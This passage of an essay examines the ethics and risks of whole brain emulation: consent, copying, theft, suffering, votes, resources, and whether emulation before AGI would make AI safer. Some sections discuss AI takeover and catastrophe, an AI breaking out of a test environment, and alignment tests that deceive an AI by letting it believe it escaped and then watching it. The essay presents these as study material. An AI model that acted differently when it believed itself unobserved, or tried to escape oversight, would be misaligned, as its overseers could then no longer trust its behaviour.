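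Sandberg discusses what people would owe to these flawed and distressed versions. Continuing to run one for its data resembles experimenting on an injured patient, and deleting it may kill someone. Saving its state and stopping it avoids both problems, since it would feel nothing while stored and somebody might later learn to repair it. But a repair might need details that the scan missed, and the laboratory would have little reason to pay for repairs once it had a working version.

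The volunteer signed a consent form while alive, and the emulation would remember signing it. But the first volunteers couldn't have known what they were agreeing to, because nobody had ever woken up as an emulation. A person who accepts a 10% chance of brain damage from an operation is gambling with one life. If a project makes a thousand different attempts from one scan and a tenth go wrong, a hundred damaged people will wake up. It would be odd to tell them they had lost a fair gamble, when the volunteer knew that some of them were bound to exist.

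Consent also has to be ongoing. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, an emulation can't leave unless someone lets it. It might ask to stop, but the person who consented to the emulation might have left instructions to ignore such requests during the first weeks, when it was expected to be confused. Hospitals face a similar problem when a patient with dementia resists care that she once requested. With an emulation, the laboratory that decides whether to stop would also own the results, so it would have a conflict of interest.

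### Control over time, surroundings and copies

An emulation's host could pause it, slow it, or shut off its sight and hearing. Most people depend on others for food and shelter, but not for how fast they think. Pausing might do no harm in itself, since the emulation wouldn't notice, but a father paused for ten years would wake to find that his daughter had grown up. Slowing could exclude someone from public life without any obvious cruelty. To an emulation running at a thousandth of normal speed, a month-long election campaign would seem to last about 43 minutes, which is too short to read the candidates' programmes.

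Sandberg treats this vulnerability as one of the main ethical problems of human emulation. The article *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that addressing it depends more on well-designed institutions than on individuals behaving well, and that many competing institutions would protect emulations better than a single central one. If there are many hosts, an emulation whose host is cruel can at least look for another. It would need the right to take its file with it and make the old host delete every copy, but the old host could falsely claim to have done so.

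More hosts also mean more places to steal a file from. Victims of medical record theft learn of it and can sometimes limit the damage, but if thieves copy an emulation, the original may notice nothing, and the victim is the copy, a new person run on the thieves' computer. The file also holds everything the person knows, including passwords and other people's secrets.

Backups make this worse. Suppose each stored copy has a 1% chance a year of being lost and a 1% chance of being stolen, all independently. With k copies, the chance of losing every one and the chance that thieves get at least one are

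P(all lost) = 0.01^k  and  P(at least one stolen) = 1 − 0.99^k

Keeping two copies of an emulation reduces the yearly risk of losing both to one in ten thousand, but raises the yearly risk of theft to about 2%. Ten copies make total loss practically impossible but raise the risk of theft to almost 10%, so an emulation that feared torture more than death would keep very few backups.

### How much suffering fits into a day?

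The harm in such a theft could grow very fast. If n copies run at s times normal speed for a time t, they live through a total of

T = n × s × t

If a thief or a careless laboratory started a thousand copies of one distressed person at ten times normal speed and left them running for a day, the copies would together experience 10,000 days of suffering, or about 27 years. Over a three-day weekend, the total would be about 82 years, longer than most people live.

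Philosophers disagree about how to count the experiences in these runs. If all thousand runs start from one saved state and receive identical inputs, some would say that they contain a single experience occurring on many processors. Bostrom argued instead, in a 2006 paper, that running a mind twice produces twice as much experience. Some respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* also suggested that welfare might depend on clock time, regardless of how fast a mind runs.

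| | Each run counts | Identical runs count once |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced time counts | 27 years | 10 days |
| Clock time counts | 2.7 years | 1 day |

The top left figure seems the most plausible, since each copy would beg for the torment to stop and would not be comforted by another copy begging in the same words. In practice, the runs would soon diverge because small differences in their inputs would add up. Even if there were only a 1% chance that emulations feel anything, the expected suffering from one day's mistake would be about 100 days.

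### Birch's precautions

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch asks how a society should act when it can't tell whether something can feel. He calls an animal or system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if enough is known about it to design precautions. If the evidence falls short of that but more research could change this, he calls it an "investigation priority". He thinks candidates should get protection in proportion to the risk, and he wants citizens' assemblies, groups of ordinary people who hear from experts, to judge what is proportionate.

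Birch told IEEE Spectrum, in *Worry About Sentient AI*, that emulating an animal's nervous system is the most obvious route to sentient AI. According to *The edge of sentience in AI*, a reader's summary of the book, the subject became real to him when he learned that someone had loaded a version of the worm's nervous system into a Lego robot, which then moved somewhat like a worm. He considers the worm an investigation priority, not a sentience candidate, so even a perfect copy of it would be a weak case for sentience. He does consider insects candidates, so a faithful emulation of a fly would be a more serious matter. Eon's fly is probably too crude to qualify, but nobody has said how much detail would be enough.

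He also explains why a worm copied neuron by neuron might be closer to sentience than a chatbot that talks fluently about its feelings. Language models learn from human writing, so they can produce the signs that people use to recognize feeling whether or not they feel anything. Birch calls this the gaming problem. It doesn't arise for an emulated worm, which hasn't learned from human writing. A human emulation would talk about its feelings too, but its words would be better evidence of feeling than a chatbot's because they would come from a copy of the processes that produce such talk in a person. They would be weaker evidence if engineers had trained parts of the emulation to imitate human behaviour.

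His "run-ahead principle" says that regulation should stay ahead of the technology by addressing where it could credibly go as well as the risks it poses now. This suits emulation, because a laboratory with one working mouse emulation could make a million copies in an afternoon. But regulators would have to agree on which futures are credible, and experts on emulation disagree by decades about timing.

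### When safety requires cruelty

Protecting emulations from people may conflict with protecting people from emulations. Bradley and Saad argue this through the story of Emma, an emulation that a fictional company, OpenMind, builds around 2080. Her makers combine brain scans from thousands of volunteers and set many of her parameters to the average. She is barely coherent at first. She takes several million years of simulated brain activity to reach a state like dreaming or psychosis, and about another million to think clearly.

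OpenMind then has to align her by giving her goals that fit human values and checking that she keeps them. It lets her believe that she has escaped, and watches what she does. When she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her and try again. They attach fear to unwanted thoughts until she stops having them, and they put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals change. This stage lasts about ten million years in her experience, but just under two calendar years. At ten times normal speed, that would require roughly half a million copies running continuously. Tests on groups of copies then take another ten billion years of experience.

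Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in this treatment. OpenMind creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, and makes others suffer. It deceives, brainwashes, spies on, exploits and confines her, stunts her abilities, and denies her any political voice. Some of these wrongs follow from the purpose of the tests, because if Emma knew she was being watched, her behaviour wouldn't show what she would do when free. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating powerful minds until someone finds a better way to align them, since a company that creates such a mind also has strong reasons to align it.

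They consider three defences that OpenMind might offer. It might give Emma enough pleasure to outweigh her suffering, but a thief's past generosity to the victim doesn't cancel the theft, and pleasure for a later Emma can't compensate an earlier one whom the company deleted. It might claim that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise win the race, but if every company reasoned this way, their reasoning would create the race. Or it might design Emma to welcome everything that happens to her. But her values take millions of years of training to produce, so she can't consent in advance to the process that gives her those values. She also can't give informed consent to tests that work only if she is misinformed.

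Emulation is useful to the argument because people can easily imagine being Emma, and because no company yet earns money from emulations, so readers have no incentive to discount her interests. Bradley and Saad then turn to Antony, an imagined successor to today's AI models who has senses, memory and the ability to learn as he goes. He is less likely than Emma to have feelings, but if he does, they may be so unlike ours that his makers could hurt him in ways they can't imagine and so can't guard against.

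Emma, however, is an unusual emulation because she copies nobody in particular, and most of her suffering comes from the long training this requires. A good copy of one sane adult would wake with coherent thoughts and settled values. Its makers could judge those values partly from the person's past, so they would have much less reason to brainwash it. The conflict therefore depends on how much of a mind its makers have to train, and with machine-learning systems they have to train all of it.

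The main methods that writers have suggested for keeping emulations trustworthy would involve mistreating even a good copy. Staged temptations deceive the emulation, daily restarts erase part of its life, and breeding a more capable version means creating many damaged ones. Respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* disagreed about whether safety and welfare would conflict in general. Some pointed out that a well-aligned mind needs less coercion, and that tools for reading a system's internal states could reveal suffering as well as bad intentions.

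### Which problems need a human original?

Much of this applies to any mind that runs on a computer. Other problems arise only because an emulation comes from somebody.

| Problem | Any digital mind | What a human original adds |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Harm can multiply within minutes | Copies share a past, a family and a name |
| Deletion | May end a life | Relatives may regard it as a second death |
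| Suffering | May go unnoticed | Brain research shows what to look for |
| Consent | A mind can't agree to its own creation | The volunteer can agree to scanning, but perhaps not on behalf of every copy |
| Property | Someone must decide whether it can own anything | The emulation may claim the dead person's estate |
| Rights | It needs a new argument for them | It can claim rights that the person already had |

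Suppose a widower dies when his brain is scanned for emulation, and his will leaves his house to his only daughter. The emulation remembers buying the house and says that he isn't dead. If a court agrees with him, the daughter loses her inheritance, and if the company running the emulation later starts a second copy, two men have an equal claim to the house. If the court disagrees, the emulation owns nothing and may have to work for whoever pays for his computer. None of these problems arises for a digital mind that wasn't copied from a person.

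Identity and moral status are separate questions, though people often confuse them. The emulation might be a new person with the widower's memories. He would then have no claim to the house, but hurting him would be just as wrong.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that current human norms won't always suit minds whose nature differs from ours. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that their list doesn't take this warning far enough and is too conservative and anthropomorphic. This criticism is strongest for minds that don't originate from a human brain. For emulations, human norms are a reasonable starting point and fail mainly on questions about copying.

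### Votes and resources

Voting is the clearest case. An emulation that doubled its numbers every hour would have more than a million copies after 20 hours, enough to outvote a city. Parents also add voters, but their children take 18 years to reach voting age and often disagree with them. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that if digital minds greatly outnumber humans, people will have to change democracy or accept being a tiny minority of the electorate.

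Each simple rule for giving votes to copied emulations has a drawback. One vote per copy favors whoever can afford the most computers. One vote per original prevents that, but after ten years a million copies of one person, with different jobs and friends, would share a single vote. Limiting copying would keep votes equal, but it would restrict something like the freedom to have children.

Copying causes a similar problem for welfare payments. Suppose a country divides a fixed share of its income equally among its residents, which gives each human $10,000 a year. If copying then adds a hundred digital minds for every human and the economy grows tenfold, each resident gets 10 × $10,000 / 101, or about $990 a year. An emulation on cheap hardware might live well on that, but a human couldn't buy enough food to survive.

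Shulman and Bostrom also discuss minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human. A utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being would have to give such "super-beneficiaries" everything, even if humans died out. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes a compromise that Shulman and Bostrom suggest exploring, in which digital minds get almost all of society's resources and humans keep a small part. If humans kept 0.01% of an economy 10,000 times the size of today's, they would have as much in total as they have now, and the digital minds would give up almost nothing.

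*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that the paper it responds to confuses two kinds of claim. One mind might deserve more than a person because it can benefit more, or a billion minds might together deserve more because there are so many of them. Ordinary emulations would mostly have the second kind of claim, since each would have roughly human joys and pains, though it could have them with fewer resources and perhaps faster. Someone who believes in equal shares can accept that claim without accepting that any individual counts for more than another. Only a redesigned or extremely fast mind would raise the more troubling possibility that one individual deserves more than a person does.

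The summary also sets out two principles that Shulman and Bostrom rely on. If two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, their moral status should not depend on what material they run on or how they came to exist. These principles greatly strengthen the case for an emulation's moral status, because it can be compared with a human. They strengthen the case for a language model much less, since no human works as it does and nobody can say whether it has the same experience as anyone.

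### What the experts expected

Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds* in February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind as a computer system that can have experiences and can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. By their median estimates, machine learning systems were the least likely of three types of system to be capable of having experiences in principle, but much more likely than the others to be the first digital minds.

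| Type of system | Could have experiences in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum | 85% | 10% |
| Machine learning | 70% | 50% |
| No digital mind will ever exist | | 20% |

Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely digital minds to feel, because they resemble the only kind of system known to feel. They expected machine learning to produce digital minds first, because companies already spend so much on it and large brain-simulation projects have disappointed. One participant said the question about brain simulation made them want to raise their earlier estimate of the chance that digital minds are possible, which suggests that some participants had been thinking only of machine learning.

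The median participant in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 50% chance that a digital mind would exist by 2050. The median participant also expected digital minds' combined capacity for welfare to match that of a billion humans within five years of the first one, and a trillion within ten. Caviola and Saad asked participants to assume for the growth estimates that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040, so those estimates are not forecasts about emulations. One participant noted that brain simulations might face more barriers to spreading. The median participant expected digital minds' lives to be slightly positive overall, though a fifth of those who answered expected more bad than good.

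Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. The differences between groups support the warning. The median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among both the AI specialists and the digital-minds researchers, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, too few to settle anything, but they make predictions professionally and don't specialize in digital minds.

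### What planners can reuse

If the first digital minds are machine-learning systems, planners can still use the parts of the emulation literature that depend only on copying. A rule that counts runs instead of files would work for any program. So would a rule that prevents new copies from voting, or one that requires a company to store a system it might have wronged instead of deleting it. Sandberg and Birch both advise taking precautions before anyone has proved that a system can feel. That advice also applies to machine-learning systems, though the case for a particular precaution weakens as the system becomes less like a brain.

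Methods that rely on comparison with humans don't transfer to other digital minds. A monitor could check an emulation for the activity that accompanies pain in people, but a language model has no such activity, and the gaming problem makes its own reports poor evidence. An official could list decent conditions for an emulated person from the start, because that person would probably want company, rest and a future, but a new kind of mind might want none of these and might need something nobody has thought to offer.

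Other digital minds can be hard even to count. A thousand running emulations are a thousand people, or on the strictest view one person a thousand times over. But when a company uses one set of trained weights to hold a thousand conversations at once, it is unclear whether there is one mind, a thousand, or none. One survey participant suggested that current models might already have small quantities of experience scattered across very many brief "person"-moments. Until someone decides what n stands for in such a case, a planner can't use the formula for total suffering or say how many votes or shares of income the system would be owed.

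## Would it be safer to have emulation before advanced AI?

Despite these risks, emulation could be worth developing early if it made the arrival of advanced AI safer. Suppose people could choose between developing emulations before AGI, an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, and developing AGI without emulations to help them. They may never have that choice, but plans for emulation are hard to judge without knowing which option would be better.

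In an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer start to AGI. Salamon reported the result in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* and considered three ways emulations might help. Because people who attend such workshops are not a random sample, the poll result matters less than the reasons for thinking emulation would be safer.

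### The case for emulation first

Salamon and Shulman developed the argument in a 2011 conference talk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both had worked, later released the transcript (MIRI 2014). They argued that the present situation can't last, and expected it to end in lasting totalitarianism, extinction, or an intelligence explosion, controlled or uncontrolled. They thought a world with emulations couldn't last either, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster. That world would lead to AGI or to a permanent halt in research. Salamon thought the route through emulation probably had better odds of a good ending.

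One reason to want emulation first is that people could prepare for it in advance. Psychologists already know a lot about how humans respond to reward, rank and temptation, so a project could choose its candidates and design the rules they would live under years before the first scan. Nobody can do this for an AI whose design doesn't exist yet. Salamon pointed out that developers in an arms race have an incentive to give up safety for speed, and a safety measure that is ready beforehand wouldn't slow them down. The preparation would be incomplete, though, since no psychologist has studied a person who can be copied.

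She also hoped that emulations would coordinate more easily and take a longer view, because they might live indefinitely and would already have seen one technology transform the world. That could be true of a small group of emulated scientists with secure lives. It doesn't fit Hanson's economy well, because most workers there end or retire after one working day.

Her other reasons depend on speed. Salamon quoted Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Computers keep improving and human brains don't, but emulations would speed up along with the computers. If an AI took one second to break out of a test environment, an emulated supervisor running a thousand times faster than a human would experience that second as nearly 17 minutes, and several copies could share the watching.

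Fast researchers would also do more thinking for each experiment. If an experimental AI took a month to train, emulations running at a thousand times human speed would experience the wait as 83 years, so they would have a strong reason to predict the result beforehand. Salamon expected this to favour deep theoretical understanding over brute force. That would help enormously if theory alone can make an AI safe. But researchers may be able to find some faults only by training a system and observing what it does, and thinking faster won't speed up those tests.

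### What a four-year lead is worth

Salamon's most striking example concerns a project that is ahead of its rivals. The United States built a nuclear bomb four years before the next country did. If a project with a similar lead reached emulation first, it could spend the lead at its emulations' speed rather than at ours. With a lead of L calendar years and emulations running s times as fast as people, the time available for careful work is

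subjective lead = L × s

Four calendar years amount to 4,000 years for emulations running at a thousand times human speed, and to 20 years at five times human speed, which the memo discussed earlier gives as the limit for early emulations.

Twenty extra years would still be valuable. A thousand emulated researchers could do 20,000 person-years of work in that time, though, as Sandberg argued, parallel work is a poor substitute for consecutive thought. But humans could run a 20-year research programme themselves if they started early enough, whereas no human institution could provide what the version with 4,000 years offers.

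The lead would also have to last. Soviet spies helped shorten the American lead in nuclear weapons. If a rival stole the emulation software after a year, the leader would have had 1,000 subjective years to itself, or five at the lower speed, and from then on both sides would think equally fast. Nothing would force the leader to use its lead for safety work, and it could instead build AGI before anyone could object.

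Another difficulty is that the thousandfold speed requires a great deal of spare hardware, as Salamon said. Such a large hardware overhang would also make emulation arrive suddenly and give one project its best chance of seizing power. Emulation would therefore be most dangerous in the same circumstances where it would help most to make AGI safe.

### Bostrom's two transitions

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered three supposed advantages of emulations over other AI: people understand them better, they would inherit human values, and they would lead to a slower take-off, meaning a slower rise from human-level to far greater abilities. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, he replied to the first that people would understand modified emulations less well than unmodified ones, while engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand. He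 replied to the second that copying someone's values might require a more accurate emulation than copying their usefulness at work.

The take-off might be slower if emulation came first, because emulations would be faster and more numerous than humans but not much cleverer. Bostrom wasn't sure of this, and the summary's notes add that emulation might advance unusually abruptly. A slow take-off would give people more time to respond, but would also make it more likely that many powerful groups emerge at once, which Bostrom thought was bad.

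His main objection would remain even if all three advantages were real. Emulation probably wouldn't be the last dangerous technology, because AGI not copied from a brain could eventually become more powerful than emulations. People who developed emulation first would have to survive two transitions instead of one.

Let *a* be the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe if it arrives first. Let *e* be the chance that the arrival of emulation causes one, and *b* the chance that AGI causes one later, in a world that has come through emulation safely. Emulation first is safer only if

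e + (1 − e) × b < a

The factor (1 − e) appears because the later danger from AGI matters only if emulation hasn't already caused a catastrophe. Suppose that *a* is 20% and *e* is 8%. Then *b* must be below

(0.20 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) = 0.13

or about 13%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows any of the three. But they show that emulations would have to reduce the risk from AGI by about a third just to make up for the risk they brought with them. If they reduced it to 5%, the total would be 12.6%, comfortably better than 20%. If they didn't reduce it at all, the total would be 26.4%.

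Bostrom gave several reasons to expect *b* to be lower than *a*. The second transition should be less explosive, because the world would already contain many fast minds when AGI arrived. An AI is probably easier to control if it isn't much cleverer than its controllers. Emulations smarter than today's researchers would be better at the work, and the group leading in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AGI without much disturbance. According to the summary, he concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its total effect across both transitions is unclear.

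Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, reads Bostrom as leaning towards AGI first, and disagrees with him. He thinks *e* is small. The world already has billions of minds with human-level intelligence and none of them has taken it over, so the first emulation probably wouldn't either. Its messy brain would be hard to improve quickly, which would give people time to stop it if it turned out to be dangerous. This argument is reasonable for one emulation running at ordinary speed, but most scenarios in which emulations seize power involve a great many copies.

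Eth's case that *b* would be low is stronger. Public debate over the first candidates for emulation should favour people who are unusually ethical and intelligent, and he thinks that if a team of their emulations couldn't build AGI safely, ordinary humans would be even less likely to. The emulations could also help to teach AI what people want, which it can learn partly from feedback on its behaviour. A human can give only so much feedback, but an emulation running at a thousand times normal speed could give a thousand times as much. More feedback helps only if it is good, however, and an AI that had learned to please its teachers would get more practice at pleasing them.

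### Does AGI remove the danger from emulation?

The right-hand side of Bostrom's comparison contains only *a*, which assumes that emulation can no longer cause a catastrophe once people have safely developed AGI. *Book review* (2014), a review of *Superintelligence* on the blog Bayesian Investor, rejects this assumption. It gives a higher probability than Bostrom does to people building several AGIs independently, with these forming only a loose alliance. Such an alliance might not stop competition among emulations from driving out human traits, or ensure that ordinary humans had enough to live on.

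If *f* is the risk from emulation in a world that has already survived AGI, then AGI first carries a total risk of

a + (1 − a) × f

With *a* at 20% and *f* at 4%, the combined risk is 23.2%, and developing emulation first is safer if *b* is below about 16.5%, instead of 13%. Bostrom's simpler version is right if a single well-behaved superintelligence takes charge, because it could supervise emulation or forbid it. How much *f* adds therefore depends on how firmly anyone is in control after AGI arrives.

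Salamon and Shulman allow that emulations could agree to stop AGI research permanently. If they did, *b* would fall almost to zero and there would be only one transition. But a permanent ban would need worldwide enforcement, which could itself become a tyranny, so *e* would probably rise and offset some of the reduction in *b*.

Salamon also mentioned a sequence that the formula doesn't cover. People might build a limited AGI that they could only partly control, use it to develop emulation, and then have the emulations help design something more advanced. The limited AGI would pose its own danger, and a project would have to trust it with work on human brains before there were emulations to check it.

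### Would emulations race to build AI?

Emulations reduce *b* only if they use their abilities carefully. Eth examined what Hanson's predictions in *The Age of Em* imply for AGI. Hanson expects most emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people, and gives weaker evidence that they would also be more law-abiding and better at preparing for disasters. These traits should all help, but Hanson's world is also far more competitive than ours, and Eth acknowledges that its firms might consider safeguards too expensive. Competition would also make the unusually ethical emulations Eth hopes for less likely, since customers would choose the most profitable workers.

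*Book review* argues that if emulation and AGI arrive close enough together for us to influence the order, the time between them will be too short for competition to change much. This is true if emulations run at about our own speed, but if they run a thousand times faster, one year between the two would contain a thousand years of emulated business and politics. Eth makes the related point that Hanson's emulation economy could form only if emulations became cheaper than human workers and spread through most jobs before any of them built AGI.

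Shulman warned that fast and numerous emulations could create more capable successors in an intelligence explosion. In the comments on the review, a reader called Paul gave a probability of not much less than 50% that working emulations would fairly soon let people design useful algorithms that were based partly on the brain but weren't human. He was less sure whether this would be better or worse than the present situation. If he is right about the timing, emulations might have very little of the extra time Salamon hoped for.

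Paul and the reviewer also disagreed about whether the emulations doing this work would still be recognizably human. The reviewer observed that caffeine and the wakefulness drug modafinil make people somewhat more productive without making them less human, whereas drugs that change personality more tend to reduce productivity, so the profitable edits should be mild. Paul replied that a project could repeat a mild improvement dozens of times and end up with emulations very different from those it started with. He thought avoiding this would take real effort but probably wouldn't reduce productivity much. A project with a comfortable lead would probably make that effort, but one in a close race might not.

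### Can one number cover both dangers?

*Book review* also questions a figure in Bostrom's book which suggests that emulation is about as risky as AGI. Competition from emulations might leave many humans without enough resources to survive. The reviewer finds this frightening, but not comparable to an extinction that ends all future generations. A human-derived mind that conquered the world would not be safe, judging by people who have taken over large countries, but the reviewer still prefers it to an AI with meaningless goals.

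The formula counts every catastrophe as equally bad. If an emulation catastrophe were only a quarter as bad as one caused by AGI, its 8% risk would count as 2%, and emulation first would still be better with *b* at almost 20%. But if the danger from emulation were mainly permanent tyranny, and someone considered that three times as bad as extinction, the 8% would count as 24%. That is already more than *a*, so emulation first would be worse even if the second transition were perfectly safe. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about which order is better because their values differ.

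The formula omits some harms. Bradley and Saad hold that acceptable AI development has to avoid both mistreating minds that matter morally and creating AI that threatens humanity. An emulation programme could make AGI safe and still cause a great deal of suffering along the way. AGI might suffer too, but the case for thinking that emulations would is stronger.

According to the summary of Bostrom's chapter, the case for waiting for a safer order also depends on whose interests count. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to want advanced AI soon, whether or not emulation comes first, because it might save those people from dying of old age. A long wait is easier to accept for someone who gives equal weight to future generations.

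### The pessimist's answer

In a 2022 profile that draws on Bostrom's list, 80,000 Hours gives three considerations in favour of developing emulation first and three against. Emulation might be easier to understand than other AI because people have so much experience of human intelligence, it might inherit human motives, and emulations of simple animals would probably give some warning before a human one. But emulation is itself a form of transformative AI, so working on it brings transformative AI closer. The research might also help people build neuromorphic AI, and there would still be a second transition, to other forms of advanced AI. 80,000 Hours leaves open whether speeding up emulation would be good overall, but says the work could be extremely valuable for someone who is pessimistic about other forms of AI, provided it makes emulation substantially more likely to come first.

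The formula shows why pessimism matters so much. In this table *e* stays at 8%, and the last column shows how much emulations would have to reduce AGI risk for the two orders to be equally safe.

| Risk if AGI comes first (*a*) | Later AGI risk at break-even (*b*) | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 78% |
| 20% | 13% | 35% |
| 50% | 46% | 9% |
| 90% | 89% | 1% |

If AGI has a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe, emulations would need to reduce that risk only slightly to be worth having first. Even if they didn't reduce it at all, having them first would raise the total risk by just 0.8 percentage points, because most of the futures that emulation might ruin were already likely to go badly. If AGI's chance of ending in catastrophe were 10%, having emulations first without that benefit would add 7.2 points.

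The reason for the pessimism also matters. Someone who expects disaster because companies and governments handle powerful technology recklessly should expect them to handle emulation recklessly too. If that raised *e* to 60%, the 90% pessimist would need *b* to be below 75%, a much harder condition to meet. Someone who thinks that no mind could ever make AGI safe has no reason to expect emulations to help. Developing emulation first makes most sense to someone who thinks the problem is soluble but that human researchers won't solve it in time.

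Even that person might not want to fund emulation research, because they may not be able to bring about the order they prefer. In the example where *b* is 5%, changing the order would reduce the total risk from 20% to 12.6%, or by 7.4 percentage points. A programme that made emulation one percentage point more likely to come first would reduce the risk by a hundredth of that, or 0.074 points, and any help it gave to neuromorphic AI would make the benefit smaller. Eth, who favours emulation first, supports speeding it up only if this doesn't make neuromorphic AI more likely to arrive before it.

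## Can emulation arrive in time to affect the AI transition?

People can choose to have emulation before AGI only if emulation can be ready first. Most forecasts suggest that it won't be, and running an emulation on today's hardware would cost far more per hour than any human worker. AI will more likely come first and then help build emulations. Some of the same dangers would then arise with much less warning.

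### When might each arrive?

In his article for Asimov Press, Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Both estimates assume that researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons. He calls these figures optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer.

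Even the optimistic dates depend on mapping becoming much cheaper. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, puts the present cost of mapping a mouse neuron at more than $1,000, or over $70 billion for the whole brain. To emulate a mouse for $1 billion, that cost would have to fall at least 70-fold. Emulating a human for $30 billion would allow about 35 cents per neuron, so the cost would have to fall roughly 3,000-fold. Schons also writes that nobody knows how accurate an emulation must be to preserve a particular person, so an emulation that keeps someone's memories could take longer than one that only works like a human brain. An older estimate by Sandberg, cited in *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, has a median arrival date of 2064.

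Forecasts of AGI made in 2026 disagree by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median date of 2050 for its expert panel and 2047 for its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

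The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR, which measures this length, estimated in spring 2026 that one model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. At that rate, seven more doublings would bring the length to about 2,000 hours, a working year, in the second half of 2028. However, METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours, and an AI that could complete half of year-long tasks might still fall short of AGI.

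| | Date |
|---|---|
| AI completes year-long tasks half the time, if the AI Futures trend holds | second half of 2028 |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | 2047 |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute experts | 2050 |
| Human emulation, Schons's optimistic estimate | late 2040s |
| Human emulation, Sandberg's median | 2064 |
| Human emulation, Schons's estimate with 20 to 50 years' delay | late 2060s to late 2090s |

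If the AI Futures trend holds, AI will be about two decades ahead of emulation. The institute's dates suggest that the two will arrive at about the same time only when compared with an estimate whose author calls it optimistic. Emulation researchers also hope that AI will speed up their work, so if AGI takes until 2050, they will probably have had less help from AI by then.

### The scan, and the year after AGI

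The most detailed argument that emulation will come too late is the 2026 LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds* credits it to the user djbinder, who is almost certainly Damon Binder. On the Effective Altruism Forum, djbinder describes himself as a biosecurity researcher at Open Philanthropy with a physics doctorate and a past job at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Damon Binder*, a profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes the same career. He wrote the memo with Claude Opus 4.6, which drafted most of the appendices, but says the ideas are his own and that he edited the main text extensively.

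Binder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. He therefore asks how soon a human emulation could follow if AGI arrived tomorrow, starting with the scan. In a recent demonstration of expansion microscopy, one microscope imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, imaging a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take one microscope about 900,000 years. Other microscopes collect images 56 times as fast, but not yet at a fine enough resolution. If engineers could combine that speed with the first microscope's detail, the scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years, or 64,000 if the tissue also needed four rounds of staining to show different proteins.

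AGI could take over the proofreading. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron, which would mean about 300 billion hours for a whole brain. But AGI couldn't make chemicals soak into tissue much faster or living cells mature overnight. Binder lists three steps that would have to happen largely in sequence:

1. Researchers work out the update rules by experimenting on neurons grown in dishes. Each batch takes one to three months to mature and they need at least two batches, so this takes 3 to 12 months.
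2. They scan and emulate at least one mouse and compare it with living mice, which takes 2 to 4 months.
3. They scan a human brain and build the emulation, which takes another 2 to 4 months.

These times add up to between 7 and 20 months. Binder's very optimistic total is about six months, slightly less than the sum of his own minimums, and he thinks more than a year is realistic. A cautious project might also want to emulate a monkey before a person. Finishing the human scan in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes, so AGI would have to expand today's small microscope industry enormously while the other steps were under way.

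One appendix wrongly says that a block of tissue 1 mm wide would measure 16 cm after swelling sixteenfold and fill about four litres. The correct figures are 1.6 cm and about four millilitres, so the 6,500 blocks in process at once would take up about 27 litres, not 25 to 30 cubic metres. The same appendix allows 6.5 hours to image each block, but even the faster microscope would need nearly five days. Neither mistake changes the figure of 16,000 microscope-years. The main text also says that 20 electron microscopes "took" four years to scan a mouse brain. According to Schons, the largest piece of rodent brain anyone has imaged is about one cubic millimetre, so the four-year figure must be a projection.

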